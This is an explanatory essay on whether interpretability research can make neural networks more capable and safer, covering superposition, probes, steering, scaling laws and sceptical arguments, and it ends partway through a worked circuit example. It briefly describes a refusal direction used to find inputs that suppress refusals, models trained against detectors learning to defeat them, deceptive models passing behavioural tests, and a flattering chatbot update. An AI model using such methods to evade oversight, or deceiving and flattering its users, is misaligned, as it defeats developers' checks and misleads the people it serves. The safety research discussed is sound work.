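# Can interpretability research make neural networks both more capable and safer?

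## What interpretability is and what success would mean

Interpretability research tries to explain an AI model's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. Today it mainly studies neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on large tables of numbers adjusted by an automatic training process. Most current work concerns large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces it back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn to spread their representation of a concept over several units. Studies of image-recognition networks followed in the 2010s. By mid-2024 researchers could extract very large numbers of internal features from models with billions of parameters.

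Supporters of interpretability research expect that engineers who know how networks compute will be able to build better ones, and that developers will be able to find and remove dangerous behaviour before it does harm. Many also hope that people will fear AI less once somebody can explain it. These hopes are separate, and evidence for one may not bear on the others.

### Why a visible network can still be opaque

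Suppose a small network helps sort email using two inputs. The first is 1 if the message contains the word "free" and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the sender is in the address book and 0 otherwise. A single neuron multiplies the first input by 2 and the second by −3, adds the results, and outputs the total, or 0 if the total is negative. If a message contains "free" and the sender isn't in the address book, the neuron outputs 2. If the sender is in the address book, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, so the neuron outputs 0.

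The multipliers 2 and −3 are parameters, or weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every message. The outputs 2 and 0 are activations, which change with the input. A layer is a set of neurons that take the same inputs. A deep network stacks many layers, so the activations of one become the inputs of the next.

Anyone can read this neuron because it has only two weights and its inputs are labelled. In a large model, most neurons take in unlabelled outputs from many other neurons, and there are billions of weights or more. No programmer chose those weights. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses the researcher Chris Olah's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built". His essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) contrasts them with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because somebody wrote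 the code for tipping, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it picks one word over another.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that an experimenter can record every weight and activation in a network, and every adjustment that training makes, and argues that the obstacle to understanding is therefore complexity rather than opacity. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a case that shows this complexity even at small scale. Researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network that underlies language models, to do modular addition, which is the arithmetic of a clock face. A person would add the numbers and wrap round, but the network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations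 of waves. Researchers worked this out only afterwards, although they could inspect every number in the network from the start.

According to Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher understands a network's decisions if knowing the underlying mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling the network or designing a better one. A full copy of the weights does not meet this standard, because it lets the researcher run the network but not predict what it will do with an untried input.

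### Features and superposition

The natural unit for such an explanation is the feature, a property of the input that a network represents internally. Researchers first hoped to find one feature per neuron, and in image networks they sometimes did. Amodei describes a neuron that detects cars by checking for wheels underneath. But most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

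Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, offer an explanation. A network may store more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. Two neurons and three concepts are enough to show how it works. Let the concepts be cats, contracts and violins, and give each a direction, that is, a pair of outputs for the two neurons:

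- cats: (1, 0)
- contracts: (−0.5, 0.87)
- violins: (−0.5, −0.87)

The three directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. When several concepts are present, the activations are the sum of their pairs. To read a concept, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that concept's pair and adds the two products. If only cats are present, the activations are (1, 0) and the reading for cats is 1. The reading for contracts is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the reading for violins is also −0.5. A threshold that turns negative numbers into 0 then removes both false readings.

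| Concepts present | Activations | Cats | Contracts | Violins | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cats and contracts | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two concepts are present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are present, their directions cancel and the network cannot distinguish the input from an empty one. The scheme therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together. If each appears independently in one input out of a hundred, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any of them contain more than one. If each appears in half of inputs, the share rises to four in seven. The alternative is to give cats and contracts a neuron each and drop violins. For concepts that are either present or absent, representing all three gives a smaller average squared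 error as long as each appears in fewer than a third of inputs, even if the network that drops violins guesses their average value.

Elhage and colleagues let such directions emerge from training instead of setting them by hand. They used small networks of the form x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x lists the strengths of the features, W compresses them into fewer neurons, Wᵀ reads them back, b is an adjustable offset and ReLU is the zero threshold. In one experiment, the networks had to fit five features of differing importance into two neurons. When the features were almost always present, the networks kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, they kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the threshold, crowding in extra features never helps,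 so the network stores only as many as it has neurons. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a later paper on the same model, distinguishes a partial phase, in which the directions overlap but some features are still lost, from a full phase, in which the network represents them all.

The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so large networks have far more of them than two neurons allow. But superposition makes networks harder to interpret. In the example, the first neuron outputs 1 for cats and −0.5 for each of the others, so its output alone has no single meaning. Elhage and colleagues were careful about how far their findings from small networks generalise, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

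Even the word "feature" lacks a settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and committed to none. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be a structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and causally affects behaviour connected with it. The causal requirement is why the field needs several kinds of tool.

### The main tools

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations. The researcher records activations for inputs with known labels, such as messages that mention cats and messages that do not, and trains the probe to tell the two groups apart. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Probes can also find only properties that somebody thought to label. The blog Astral Codex Ten warns that a probe trained on examples of cats as pets may miss cats used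 as a metaphor.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set, then rebuilds the original activations from that combination. In the two-neuron example, a good one would recover three features, one for each concept. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, and the name is a guess until they test it. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

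Circuit analysis is the study of how such parts work together. Researchers treat the network as a diagram of connected components and look for the small portion that carries out one task. In one model Anthropic studied, a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas first activated a feature for Texas. That feature, together with one for "capital", led the model to answer "Austin". Circuit analysis can show the intermediate steps of a computation, but often only for a narrow task or a single question.

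Ablation means switching off part of a network to see what changes. If the first neuron in the example always outputs 0, the reading for cats disappears completely, while the reading for contracts is still about 0.76. The researcher can conclude that cats depend on that neuron more than contracts do, and that removing cats this way also damages something else. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because networks sometimes have backup components that take over.

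Steering works the other way round, by adding a feature's direction to the activations or subtracting it. Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Steering shows that a direction can change behaviour, which Barez and colleagues stress is a much weaker claim than having identified the mechanism that normally produces that behaviour. Steering also has side effects when features overlap. For example, adding the direction for cats to an input about contracts lowers the contracts reading from 1 to 0.5.

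### Two senses of the word

How much evidence there is for interpretability depends on how broadly the term is defined. In the narrow sense it means mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the internal parts of a network and the computation they carry out. Barez and colleagues require such work to engage with the model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them. A probe alone doesn't qualify, but it does once the researcher uses the direction it found to change the model. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) sets a stricter standard, which requires translating the network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand.

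In the broad sense, interpretability includes any analysis of how networks learn and behave, such as how performance changes with size and how structure forms during training. Simon and colleagues describe such a science, which they call learning mechanics. They compare it to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Learning mechanics mostly studies coarse statistics of the whole network, and rarely the meaning of individual neurons.

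The case that interpretability improves capability is much easier to make if the term is used in the broad sense. Simon and colleagues can already cite scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size and training data and so help developers allocate computing power, and rules for carrying training settings over from small models to large ones. Developers can use both without knowing what any neuron represents, so neither counts as a success for mechanistic interpretability. Claims about safety usually rest on the narrow sense, since a scaling law is of little help to a developer who suspects that a particular model is deceiving its users. Simon and colleagues expect theory to help with safety partly by giving mechanistic work firmer foundations.

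### The case that understanding serves both goals

Amodei argues that many of the risks of AI come from the opacity of its models. Developers who cannot see a model's mechanisms cannot rule out behaviour that their tests failed to trigger. Deception is the hardest case, because a deceptive model would also behave well under test. Amodei compares testing a model only by its behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may yield some information but is unreliable. Examining the internals might also reveal what dangerous knowledge a model has and let developers systematically block jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get past a model's refusals.

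The same essay argues that opacity holds back useful applications. Firms avoid AI in some high-stakes settings because they cannot limit its errors, and mortgage lenders must by law be able to explain their decisions. Biologists often cannot understand why models of DNA and proteins make the predictions they do. Solving these problems would bring real benefits, though most of them concern where people can use a model, or what they can learn from it, more than how well it performs.

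Amodei wants interpretability to work something like a medical scan, so that a developer could examine a model, treat what the scan found, and scan it again. In 2025 Amodei was willing to bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, but also thought that extremely powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, and so described a race between the two. Anthropic set itself the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. The essay acknowledges that a gap remains between knowing a model's concepts and circuits and using that knowledge to reduce risk. It also assumes that people can steer AI progress but not stop it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) has since called for slower capability gains so that work on risk can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still lists interpretability among the things that determine whether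 developers lose control of a model.

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) makes the bolder claim that deep understanding would make models more capable as well as safer. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in whether this is true, as does Anthropic, which has said it will try to apply interpretability commercially. One of the paper's examples is the April 2025 ChatGPT update that made the chatbot flatter users excessively. OpenAI's testers had noticed before the release that something felt off. Goodfire argues that better internal tools might have let OpenAI trace that impression to a specific change in the model.

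Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) proposes applying this idea to training. Developers now train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again. Each training example produces a gradient, a set of small changes to the parameters that would reduce the model's error on that example. Goodfire wants to break the gradient into parts that match labelled features and choose which parts the model learns. If an example is a correct piece of mathematics written in the voice of a pirate, ordinary training teaches both the mathematics and the voice, though the developer may want only the mathematics. Deleting the pirate component does not work, because the model learns the voice in another way. Goodfire says that other algorithms avoid this problem, and has begun to report training results. If the method works at scale, it could make models more capable, because they would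 learn more of what developers want from each example, and safer, because they would learn less of what developers never intended.

The two plans conflict at one point. Amodei's scan is valuable as an independent check, but a model trained against a detector may have learned to defeat it. Goodfire proposes using lightweight tools during training and keeping different, more resource-intensive ones for testing. It admits that this solution is still hypothetical, and that tools based on the same assumptions about networks may miss the same things.

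Knowledge of mechanisms can also help an attacker. Sharkey and colleagues describe how researchers found a single direction in chat models that is causally important when the models refuse harmful requests. Other researchers then used it to search for inputs that suppress refusal. A developer can run that search to find weaknesses before release, but anyone else with access to the model's internals can run it too. Barez and colleagues conclude that the field assumes understanding leads to safer systems and has largely left that assumption untested.

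### Ability, safety and fear

Testing it requires some agreement on what would count as success, and the standard differs for each of the three hopes.

Capability covers both what a model can do and how much data, computing and time it takes to get there. The best evidence that interpretability improves capability would be a model that developers built or changed using an interpretability finding, and that outperforms one built with the same resources but without the finding. Evidence that a discovery came before an improvement is weaker, since the improvement might have happened anyway. The comparison also needs a strong baseline, which is the simpler method an engineer would otherwise have used.

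Safety means that harmful behaviour becomes rarer or less severe, or that developers catch it before it does damage. One kind of evidence is a lower rate of harmful behaviour in situations that weren't used to design the fix, with the model's useful abilities intact. Auditing games, in which one team deliberately trains a flaw into a model and other teams try to find it, can provide another. Amodei reports a game in which several teams found the flaw, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. Judging whether the tools helped requires knowing how teams without them do on the same flaw. It would also be evidence if a developer delayed or changed a release because of a finding about the model's internals, as long as ordinary testing had missed the problem.

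Only surveys and user studies can measure people's fear, ideally by comparing people who received an explanation with similar people who did not. A convincing but wrong explanation could reduce fear without making the model any safer, and Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or mistaken understanding among the field's risks. Good interpretability might also increase fear. Amodei notes that opacity makes it hard to find solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in models, which is one reason people disagree so sharply about those dangers. Clear evidence of either in a widely used model would alarm the public, but it would also give the developer the best chance of fixing the problem.

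## General principles of neural networks and what they have made possible

The strictest test for capability is getting a better model from the same resources, and two general principles come close to meeting it. Researchers found the first, the scaling law, by measuring networks from outside. The second, a rule for carrying training settings from small models to large ones, came from mathematical analysis of the numbers inside networks. Research on what networks represent has also produced general principles, but so far these have mostly explained results that engineers had already achieved.

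### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its error, or loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Scaling laws predict this loss from the model's size, the amount of training data and the amount of computing used in training.

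In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that loss falls along a predictable curve as models grow. They advised a developer with ten times more computing to make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times more tokens. Over the next two years the largest models kept growing, while most of them trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked the advice by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They fitted the results with this formula:

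L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The fit put it at 1.69.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

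Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments. The total computing is therefore C ≈ 6ND, and with C fixed, a larger model leaves room for fewer tokens. Substituting D = C/(6N) turns the loss into a function of N alone, and setting its derivative to zero gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point a 1% larger model would reduce the loss by exactly as much as 1% more data. Combining the condition with C = 6ND gives the best split:

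N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

Because α and β are close, both exponents are near one half. The fit gave 0.46 for model size and 0.54 for data, so a developer with ten times as much computation should make both the model and the dataset about three times larger. Two other ways of analysing the runs came even closer to an equal split. Kaplan's figures were 0.73 and 0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the difference to Kaplan's use of one learning-rate schedule for every run, which made short training runs look less effective than they could have been.

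DeepMind then tested the prediction on a large model. The new analysis implied that the computing used to train Gopher, its existing model, would produce a better model if that model were about four times smaller and trained on over four times more data. The team built this model and called it Chinchilla. The losses in the table come from putting each model's size and amount of data into the fitted formula.

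| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss according to the formula | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |

Limited data added 0.25 to Gopher's loss and limited size added only 0.05, so Gopher had far more parameters than its data justified. Chinchilla did better on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four, and it took less computing to run. This is strong evidence, because the researchers made the prediction before training Chinchilla and used the same amount of computing to train both models. But it comes from a single pair of large models, and Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and a slightly different way of splitting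 text into tokens.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching from Kaplan's law to Chinchilla's cut the computing needed by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and a factor of 4 for models the size of Google's PaLM. Kaplan's law was itself a scaling law, so part of the saving came from no longer following it.

Researchers have since revised most of the details. Hoffmann and colleagues gave the size exponent a range of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, calculated that a range this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and that it should be roughly fifty times wider. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data from the published graph and also found the range too narrow, but still put the exponent at about 0.50, which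 supports the advice to scale size and data equally.

Developers no longer follow Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, because it minimises only the cost of training. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) also includes the cost of answering users, which favours smaller models trained for longer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. New text is also running short, so *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the formula to repeated and synthetic text, counting each repeated or synthetic token as a fraction of a new one.

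The formula may be wrong at the extremes. Adding the two terms implies that extra data helps a small model as much as a large one. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that increasing both together helps more than the sum suggests, and proposed L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E. On the largest held-out models in their own experiments, this cut the average prediction error from 5.17% to 0.70%. On another group's data, it reduced the error at that scale only from 2.46% to 2.31%. The choice of formula matters because, at the computing budgets of the leading developers, the recommended token-to-parameter ratios under the two formulas differ by a factor of 100. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) likewise found that the form of the law changes the recommended model size. A fitted curve is reliable near the runs that produced it, but when two formulas both fit those runs well,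 the fits give little guidance on which to trust far beyond them.

### Settings that carry over from small models to large ones

Before training, developers must choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights. A rate that is too low wastes computation, and one that is too high makes training unstable. Trying many values on a full-size model costs too much, and the best value for a small model is usually wrong for a large one.

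A neuron with more inputs needs a lower learning rate. Suppose a neuron has n inputs, each either 1 or −1. Its starting weights are random, so their contributions largely cancel, and engineers make each weight about 1/√n to keep the size of the total near 1. The adjustments during training don't cancel, because they all push the output the same way. If every weight moves by 0.001, the output of a neuron with 100 inputs moves by 0.1, which is a modest correction. With 10,000 inputs it moves by 10, which overwhelms the original output. If the learning rate suits the 100-input neuron, scaling it in inverse proportion to the number of inputs keeps the change at 0.1 for larger neurons.

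Maximal update parametrization, or μP, extends this reasoning to every layer. It sets the learning rate to η₀ × width^c, where width is the number of neurons in a layer, and derives c mathematically so that only η₀ needs tuning. In the theoretical limit of infinite width, every workable choice of exponents either keeps the activations so close to their random starting values that the network learns no new features, or lets them change substantially throughout training. μP is the choice that lets features develop. Networks of different widths then approximate the same infinite network, so the best η₀ is nearly the same for all of them.

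Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, turned this into a method of tuning a small model and copying its settings to the large one without further tuning. They used the settings from a 40-million-parameter model to train one with 6.7 billion parameters, which beat OpenAI's published results for the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the training run. In another test, they used the settings from a 13-million-parameter model to beat the published results for BERT-large, a 350-million-parameter language model. That tuning took as much compute as training BERT-large once.

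Simon and colleagues count this method among the clearest practical successes of theory, although the mathematics does not fully explain why it works. The proofs apply to infinitely wide networks, but the method also works at finite widths where nothing guarantees that the best settings have stopped changing as the network widens. Later researchers have extended it to increases in depth as well as width.

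μP now competes with rules that engineers fit to experiments. Videau's team at Meta set the learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per adjustment) with StepLaw, an empirical formula based on model size and token count. *Quick paper review*, a critique of Simon and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, calls μP the notable exception in a field with little practical fruit, and argues that engineers could have found the same rules by experiment or from simple toy models. That may be true, but the theory did supply a usable rule, and the rule came from reasoning about what happens inside a network during training. It is interpretability only in the broad sense.

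### Similar representations in different networks

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that the representations of networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It argues that photographs and captions both reflect the same world, so a good model of either must capture much of the same structure.

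To test whether a vision model and a language model represent the world similarly, researchers can take a set of captioned photographs and find each photograph's ten nearest neighbours according to the vision model's activations. They then do the same for the captions with the language model and count how many neighbours the two lists share. If both models place a harbour close to a ferry and far from a kitchen, they represent those scenes similarly, even though one was trained only on pictures and the other only on text. Huh and colleagues found that this similarity increases as language models get better.

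*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) sets out some proposed reasons why different networks might learn similar representations. Training may favour simple representations, and fewer representations work for many tasks at once than for a single task. Simon and colleagues also cite evidence from networks' outputs, pointing to image generators with different designs that produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise.

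The degree of convergence depends on how researchers measure it. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that agreement about near neighbours holds up under closer checks, while measures of the overall geometry give much weaker support. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that such comparisons change both the scale and the kind of structure at once, and that the notion of convergence is still underspecified.

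If representations are universal, an explanation of one model would partly apply to the next, which would save interpretability researchers much repeated work. But two networks can represent the same inputs as similar and still use different circuits to process them, so similar representations are not enough for an explanation to transfer. The principle also hasn't yet had an obvious effect on engineering. When Simon and colleagues list the ways theory has helped practitioners, they mention scaling laws, hyperparameter transfer, some optimisers and methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, but not similar representations.

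### Deriving a scaling law from superposition

Fitted scaling laws don't explain why loss follows such a regular curve. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) offers an explanation based on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. The paper adapts a toy model that Elhage and colleagues built for interpretability, so research on networks' internals contributed directly to the theory of how they learn.

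Their argument is geometric. If ν directions of length 1 share a space with m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two of them is at least

√((ν − m)/(m(ν − 1)))

For cats, contracts and violins in two neurons, ν = 3 and m = 2, so the limit is 0.5, which equals the overlap of the triangle. With far more features than dimensions, the limit approaches 1/√m. The error from reading one feature while another is active depends on the square of the overlap, so it falls in proportion to 1/m. Doubling the width of the network should therefore halve this part of the loss.

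If the network instead stores only the most common features and drops the rest, the loss depends on how often the dropped features occur, so it follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do. Liu and colleagues tested both cases with 10,240 artificial features, using a training setting to control how much the features overlapped. With strong superposition, loss fell roughly as 1/m for three very different frequency patterns, but only one of the three gave a power law when superposition was weak. The 1/m rule also failed when a few features were much more common than the others.

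They then examined four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature. The overlaps between token directions shrank roughly as 1/m. Loss fell as 1/m^0.91, and the predicted exponent of 1 was slightly outside the margin of error of ±0.04. Chinchilla's published results implied an exponent of 0.88.

This supports the explanation but does not settle it. The researchers did not solve their toy model exactly, and it lacks the layers that process information in a real model. Wider language models are usually deeper too, so a fit against width also includes the benefits of depth. Vocabulary tokens may also poorly represent the abstract features that interpretability researchers study.

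Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and argue that the exponents are fixed for all current language models. They attribute a loss term proportional to 1/width to superposition, and one proportional to 1/depth to layers that average out one another's errors. A third term is proportional to the inverse cube root of training time, which they attribute to the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. Together, these terms imply that, with the best split between model size and data, the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−1/6), where C is the amount of computing, so halving that loss takes 64 times as much computing. On this view, developers can improve only the coefficients unless they find a design with better exponents.

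The formula fits the published results of three model families, including Chinchilla, but those results predate the theory, and several different curves fit them well. Liu and Gore also add their terms and treat interactions as minor corrections, whereas Videau and colleagues found that an interaction between size and data matters for large extrapolations. Simon and colleagues doubt that the measured exponents are simple fractions.

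Liu and colleagues suggest that encouraging superposition could let smaller models match larger ones. But it would also make the models harder to interpret, so acting on this finding from interpretability research could create a trade-off between capability and safety.

### The case for a scientific theory

Simon and colleagues argue that such results are the beginnings of a theory of how networks learn. Part of their evidence comes from simplified networks. If researchers remove the threshold from every neuron, they can sometimes calculate the whole course of training exactly, and they find that the network learns the strongest patterns in the data first. Real networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones.

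Other evidence comes from regularities in ordinary training. Suppose the loss is a valley with curvature s, and the network is at distance x from the bottom. One step of gradient descent, the basic training method, moves it from x to (1 − ηs)x, where η is the learning rate. If s is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. When experimenters compute every step from the full dataset, the curvature typically climbs to about 2/η and then stays near that value. It stops climbing because the growing oscillations push the network towards flatter regions, and theorists' equations for this process closely match the path the weights take. Theorists cannot yet explain why the curvature climbs in realistic networks.

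So far, researchers have correctly predicted few things about large models in advance. The best examples are Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher and the transfer of learning rates under μP. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no theory can yet reliably predict scaling exponents from the data and architecture, and they list this among ten problems they expect the field to solve within a decade. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic commentary, explains that the exponents would be a good test because each is a single number that depends on the data, architecture and training method together. A correct prediction would therefore suggest that the theory has the right framework.

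*Quick paper review* is less hopeful. It mainly criticizes the theory for having mostly explained results that were already known, and adds that deep learning engineers report little use for it in work on language models. One commenter on the review takes this failure as a sign that researchers need a theory of data instead. The reviewer doubts that such a theory would do better. The reviewer also notes that toy models of superposition have been more productive than the sophisticated mathematics, because at least one leading developer uses sparse autoencoders derived from those models in production.

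Simon and colleagues reply to such doubts that theories of small pieces can be useful long before anyone has a theory of the whole, and that most sciences took decades to mature. So far, the critics are right about much of the mathematics. Their case against scaling laws, which developers use to plan expensive training runs, is weaker, though a curve fitted to past runs is a modest theory.

### Average error and individual failures

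The main limitation of these principles for safety is that they describe averages. If a model behaves badly on one token in a million, and its loss on that token is 10 higher than it should be, its average loss rises by only 0.00001. The improved law of Videau and colleagues is typically off by about 0.4%, even within the range of its data. For a loss of 2, that is an error of 0.008, which is 800 times the effect of the bad behaviour. A deceptive model might not have a higher loss at all, since a model can predict text well and still deceive users.

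Lower loss does not necessarily reduce even common kinds of harm. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher, but its output was about as toxic. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 passages from each model without a prompt and scored them with an automatic toxicity detector. Chinchilla averaged 0.087 and Gopher 0.081, a negligible difference. Other measures did improve. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the score without worked examples rose from 29.5% for Gopher to 43.6% for Chinchilla. On a test of gender bias, Chinchilla was better at working out whom a pronoun referred to, but the gain was 8.3 percentage points for female pronouns and only 3.2 for male ones. The scaling law did not predict any of these differences between the two models.

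Simon and colleagues deliberately aim for accurate average-case predictions rather than worst-case guarantees. They hope to give mechanistic interpretability firmer foundations, partly by testing assumptions that researchers now take largely on trust: that features are directions in the activations, that each mechanism is located in an identifiable part of the network, that only a few mechanisms matter for any one input, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. An auditor who finds no deceptive feature in a model needs to know whether these assumptions hold for that model, which the theory cannot yet establish.

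## Theoretical reasons to doubt that large networks can be understood

Interpretability research can succeed only if people can understand the important parts of what a network does, and nobody has proved that they can. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Some of the concepts a model uses, such as cats or contracts, are already familiar to people. People could learn others with effort and a good explanation. A model may also rely on what the paper calls alien concepts, which matter to its behaviour but which no explanation could convey to a person.

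The strong version of the principle holds that people can understand everything important to an AI's behaviour, given enough time, memory aids and good explanations. The weak version holds that they can understand most of it. Both apply only to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave others to define. They don't argue that either version is true, only that mechanistic interpretability will fail if the weak version is false, and they invite philosophers and complexity theorists to settle the question.

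Even if the weak version is true, it may not be enough for safety. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that "most" could mean a share of the variance in a model's behaviour. A rare harmful behaviour would add little to that variance, just as it adds little to average loss, so an explanation could account for 99.9% of the variance and still leave the behaviour out.

### Explanations too long to use

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that people probably can't understand large models. An advanced model stores its abilities in terabytes of weights, while a person can work with an explanation of perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. The explanation would therefore have to be about a billion times smaller than the weights. If an explanation that short captured the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably use it to build a vastly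 smaller model that did the same job. They can't do this, so such an explanation probably doesn't exist.

Hendrycks and Hiscott quote a 2018 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton said that if there were simple rules for deciding whether a picture contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved the problem ages ago. *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (KDnuggets, 2015) had already observed that people sometimes build complex models because they cannot state the hypothesis concisely themselves. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that people often cannot explain their own decisions either. A driver who picks one parking space over the next may have responded to dozens of small cues without noticing any of them.

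One reply is that a large network can have a short explanation. The network that learned modular addition had far too many weights for anyone to take in, but its method can be explained in a few sentences about waves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that such cases should be expected in general, because a network that does well on new inputs must have learned regularities in its training data, and regularities make a short description possible. This shows that some compression is possible, but not that a model that writes software and translates poetry can be compressed by a factor of a billion.

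A partial explanation can also be useful. A bank that wants to know whether a model uses postcodes to set credit limits does not need to know how the model conjugates French verbs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that how good an explanation must be depends on its purpose, so a rough one may be enough to steer a model, but a guarantee about the model's behaviour needs a much more precise one.

Hendrycks and Hiscott accept part of this. They point out that meteorologists forecast the weather without tracing molecules, and they recommend studying networks from the top down in the same way. Hendrycks works on representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and then strengthens or suppresses them. Representation engineering is still interpretability in the broad sense. They object to explaining networks by starting from individual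 neurons and circuits, and they also cite the poor record of several methods that do this.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responds by comparing neural networks with living things instead. Networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, and biologists are not discouraged. The point is fair as regards access, since no biologist can record every event in a cell. But biologists have no complete account of any animal either, so their success supports the hope for useful partial explanations but provides little evidence about complete ones.

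Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument therefore gives reason to doubt that one person could hold a complete account of a large model in mind. It does not rule out partial accounts. But much of a model's complexity deals with unusual cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and short explanations leave out these cases first, even though they are often the dangerous ones.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

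Researchers usually accept a circuit as the explanation of a behaviour if it reproduces the behaviour by itself and has no unnecessary parts. If several different circuits pass this test, the test does not show which of them, if any, is the mechanism the network uses.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network has two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and six components:

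| Component | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 | b |
| 2 | a |
| 3 | a |
| 4 | 1 if a and b differ, otherwise 0 |
| 5 | 1 if a and b differ, otherwise 0 |
| 6 | always 0 |

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components output 1, and 0 otherwise. Components 2 and 3 cancel each other, as do 4 and 5, so the network always outputs b.

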